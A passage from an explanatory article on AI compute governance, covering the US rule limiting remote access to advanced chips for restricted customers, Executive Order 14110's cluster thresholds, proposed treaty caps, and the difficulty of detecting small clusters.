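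Those older limits counted shipments, whereas the new one counts the capacity customers can use, apparently regardless of how long they use it. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed the limit, while one that rented 700 for a year would stay under it, even though it used about 256 times as many GPU-hours.

### Which customers and chips count

Lawyers' summaries differ on whether the limit of 12 million TPP applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes access by "a company", while WilmerHale and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both refer to "companies". If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, each firm is under the limit at 7.9 million TPP, but together they exceed it at 15.8 million. Until BIS clarifies this,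 a data centre should count the total computing power it rents to all restricted customers.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings if it runs them as one system. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", even when the only links are digital. A customer's subsidiaries and intermediaries can count too. If a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the restricted use.

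An older control uses a percentage instead. BIS now says that since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence whenever a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing power. The two tests can give different answers:

| Data centre | Restricted company's share | TPP it can use | Over 12 million? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s | 400 H100s | 6.3 million | No | Yes |
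| 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 158 million | Yes | No |

A supplier needs a licence in either case, so staying below 12 million isn't enough.

The new limit doesn't cover computing power in US data centres, because a supplier that installs chips there hasn't exported them. Chips that fall below BIS's technical limits for advanced chips, as the H20 did under the 2023 limits, probably don't count towards the total either. If they don't, a Chinese company could rent a very large H20 cluster for generating text, unless BIS used its separate power to require licences for particular items.

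The rule also exempts chips that only run "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos to show to users. TPP doesn't help enforce this exemption, because a chip has the same TPP whether it ranks videos or trains a language model. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Malaysia's Johor region, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A broad reading of the exemption could exclude much of DayOne's capacity from the rule.

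ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Splitting it up to stay within the limit would take almost 1,600 unlinked data centres, which isn't realistic. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops would put the growth of China's most advanced computing capacity slightly more than a month behind by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk describes its capacity figures as illustrative and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule fully.

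Data centres that already provide this much access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, since Congress hasn't passed a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

### Limits on a cluster's speed

The revoked Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large computing clusters as well as large training runs. The limit was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second, in one data centre with fast networking. The order didn't specify a precision, so the number of chips it allowed varied enormously:

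| Chip and precision | Chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,500 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 20,000 |
| GB300, 4-bit | 6,700 |

Since the order referred to the theoretical maximum, the 4-bit row is the natural one to use for GB300s. Weighting operations by bit length would have made the limit more stable. A limit of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits equals 1.6 billion TPP, which would allow about 26,700 GB300s.

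Some proposed treaties would also limit clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and notes that a limit can be set in FLOP, FLOP/s or TPP. One of the eight, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of a running model at 10^20 FLOP/s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

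Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit speed of 15,824 trillion FLOP/s. A single H100 has a TPP of 15,824 at 16 bits, so confusing the two units would produce an error of a factor of 16. The treaty's limit is about 253,000 TPP, which five GB300s would exceed.

The earlier equation for work also gives the time that a cluster would need to reach a limit on training runs. At 40% utilisation, clusters at each limit would take this long to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP:

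| Cluster | Peak, FLOP/s | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^16 | 50 years |
| 757 H100s, 16-bit | 7.5 × 10^17 | 386 days |
| Limit in Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 | 2.9 days |

With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the times for the H100 clusters would halve. The time for the executive order's limit would stay the same, because that limit is a fixed speed, however many chips are needed to reach it.

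The rule on rented chips therefore allows substantial training despite its low limit. A company with 757 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in a little over four months. The executive order's limit on cluster speed was far looser, since a cluster at that limit could pass the order's training limit of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

The 16-chip limit is consistent with the draft treaty's training thresholds. A cluster of that size would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. Combining 100 of these clusters would cut the five years to 18 days, if slow connections between them didn't reduce utilisation. Inspectors would therefore have to find hidden clusters as well as monitor the declared ones.

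Small clusters are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which they equate to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. By the earlier ratios, that chip count is a little high for a site full of GB200s and about double the correct number for one full of H100s. Sixteen H100s need only about 33 kilowatts, including cooling, which is a three-hundredth of the 10-megawatt threshold. Even a cluster at the limit for rented chips would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

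Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a treaty's limits are lowered, finding hidden chips would be the first part to fail. Tracking new chips would remain feasible because only a few companies can make them. To find existing chips, inspectors would depend mostly on informants and sales records, which have gaps. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but had identified the building for only 15% of them.
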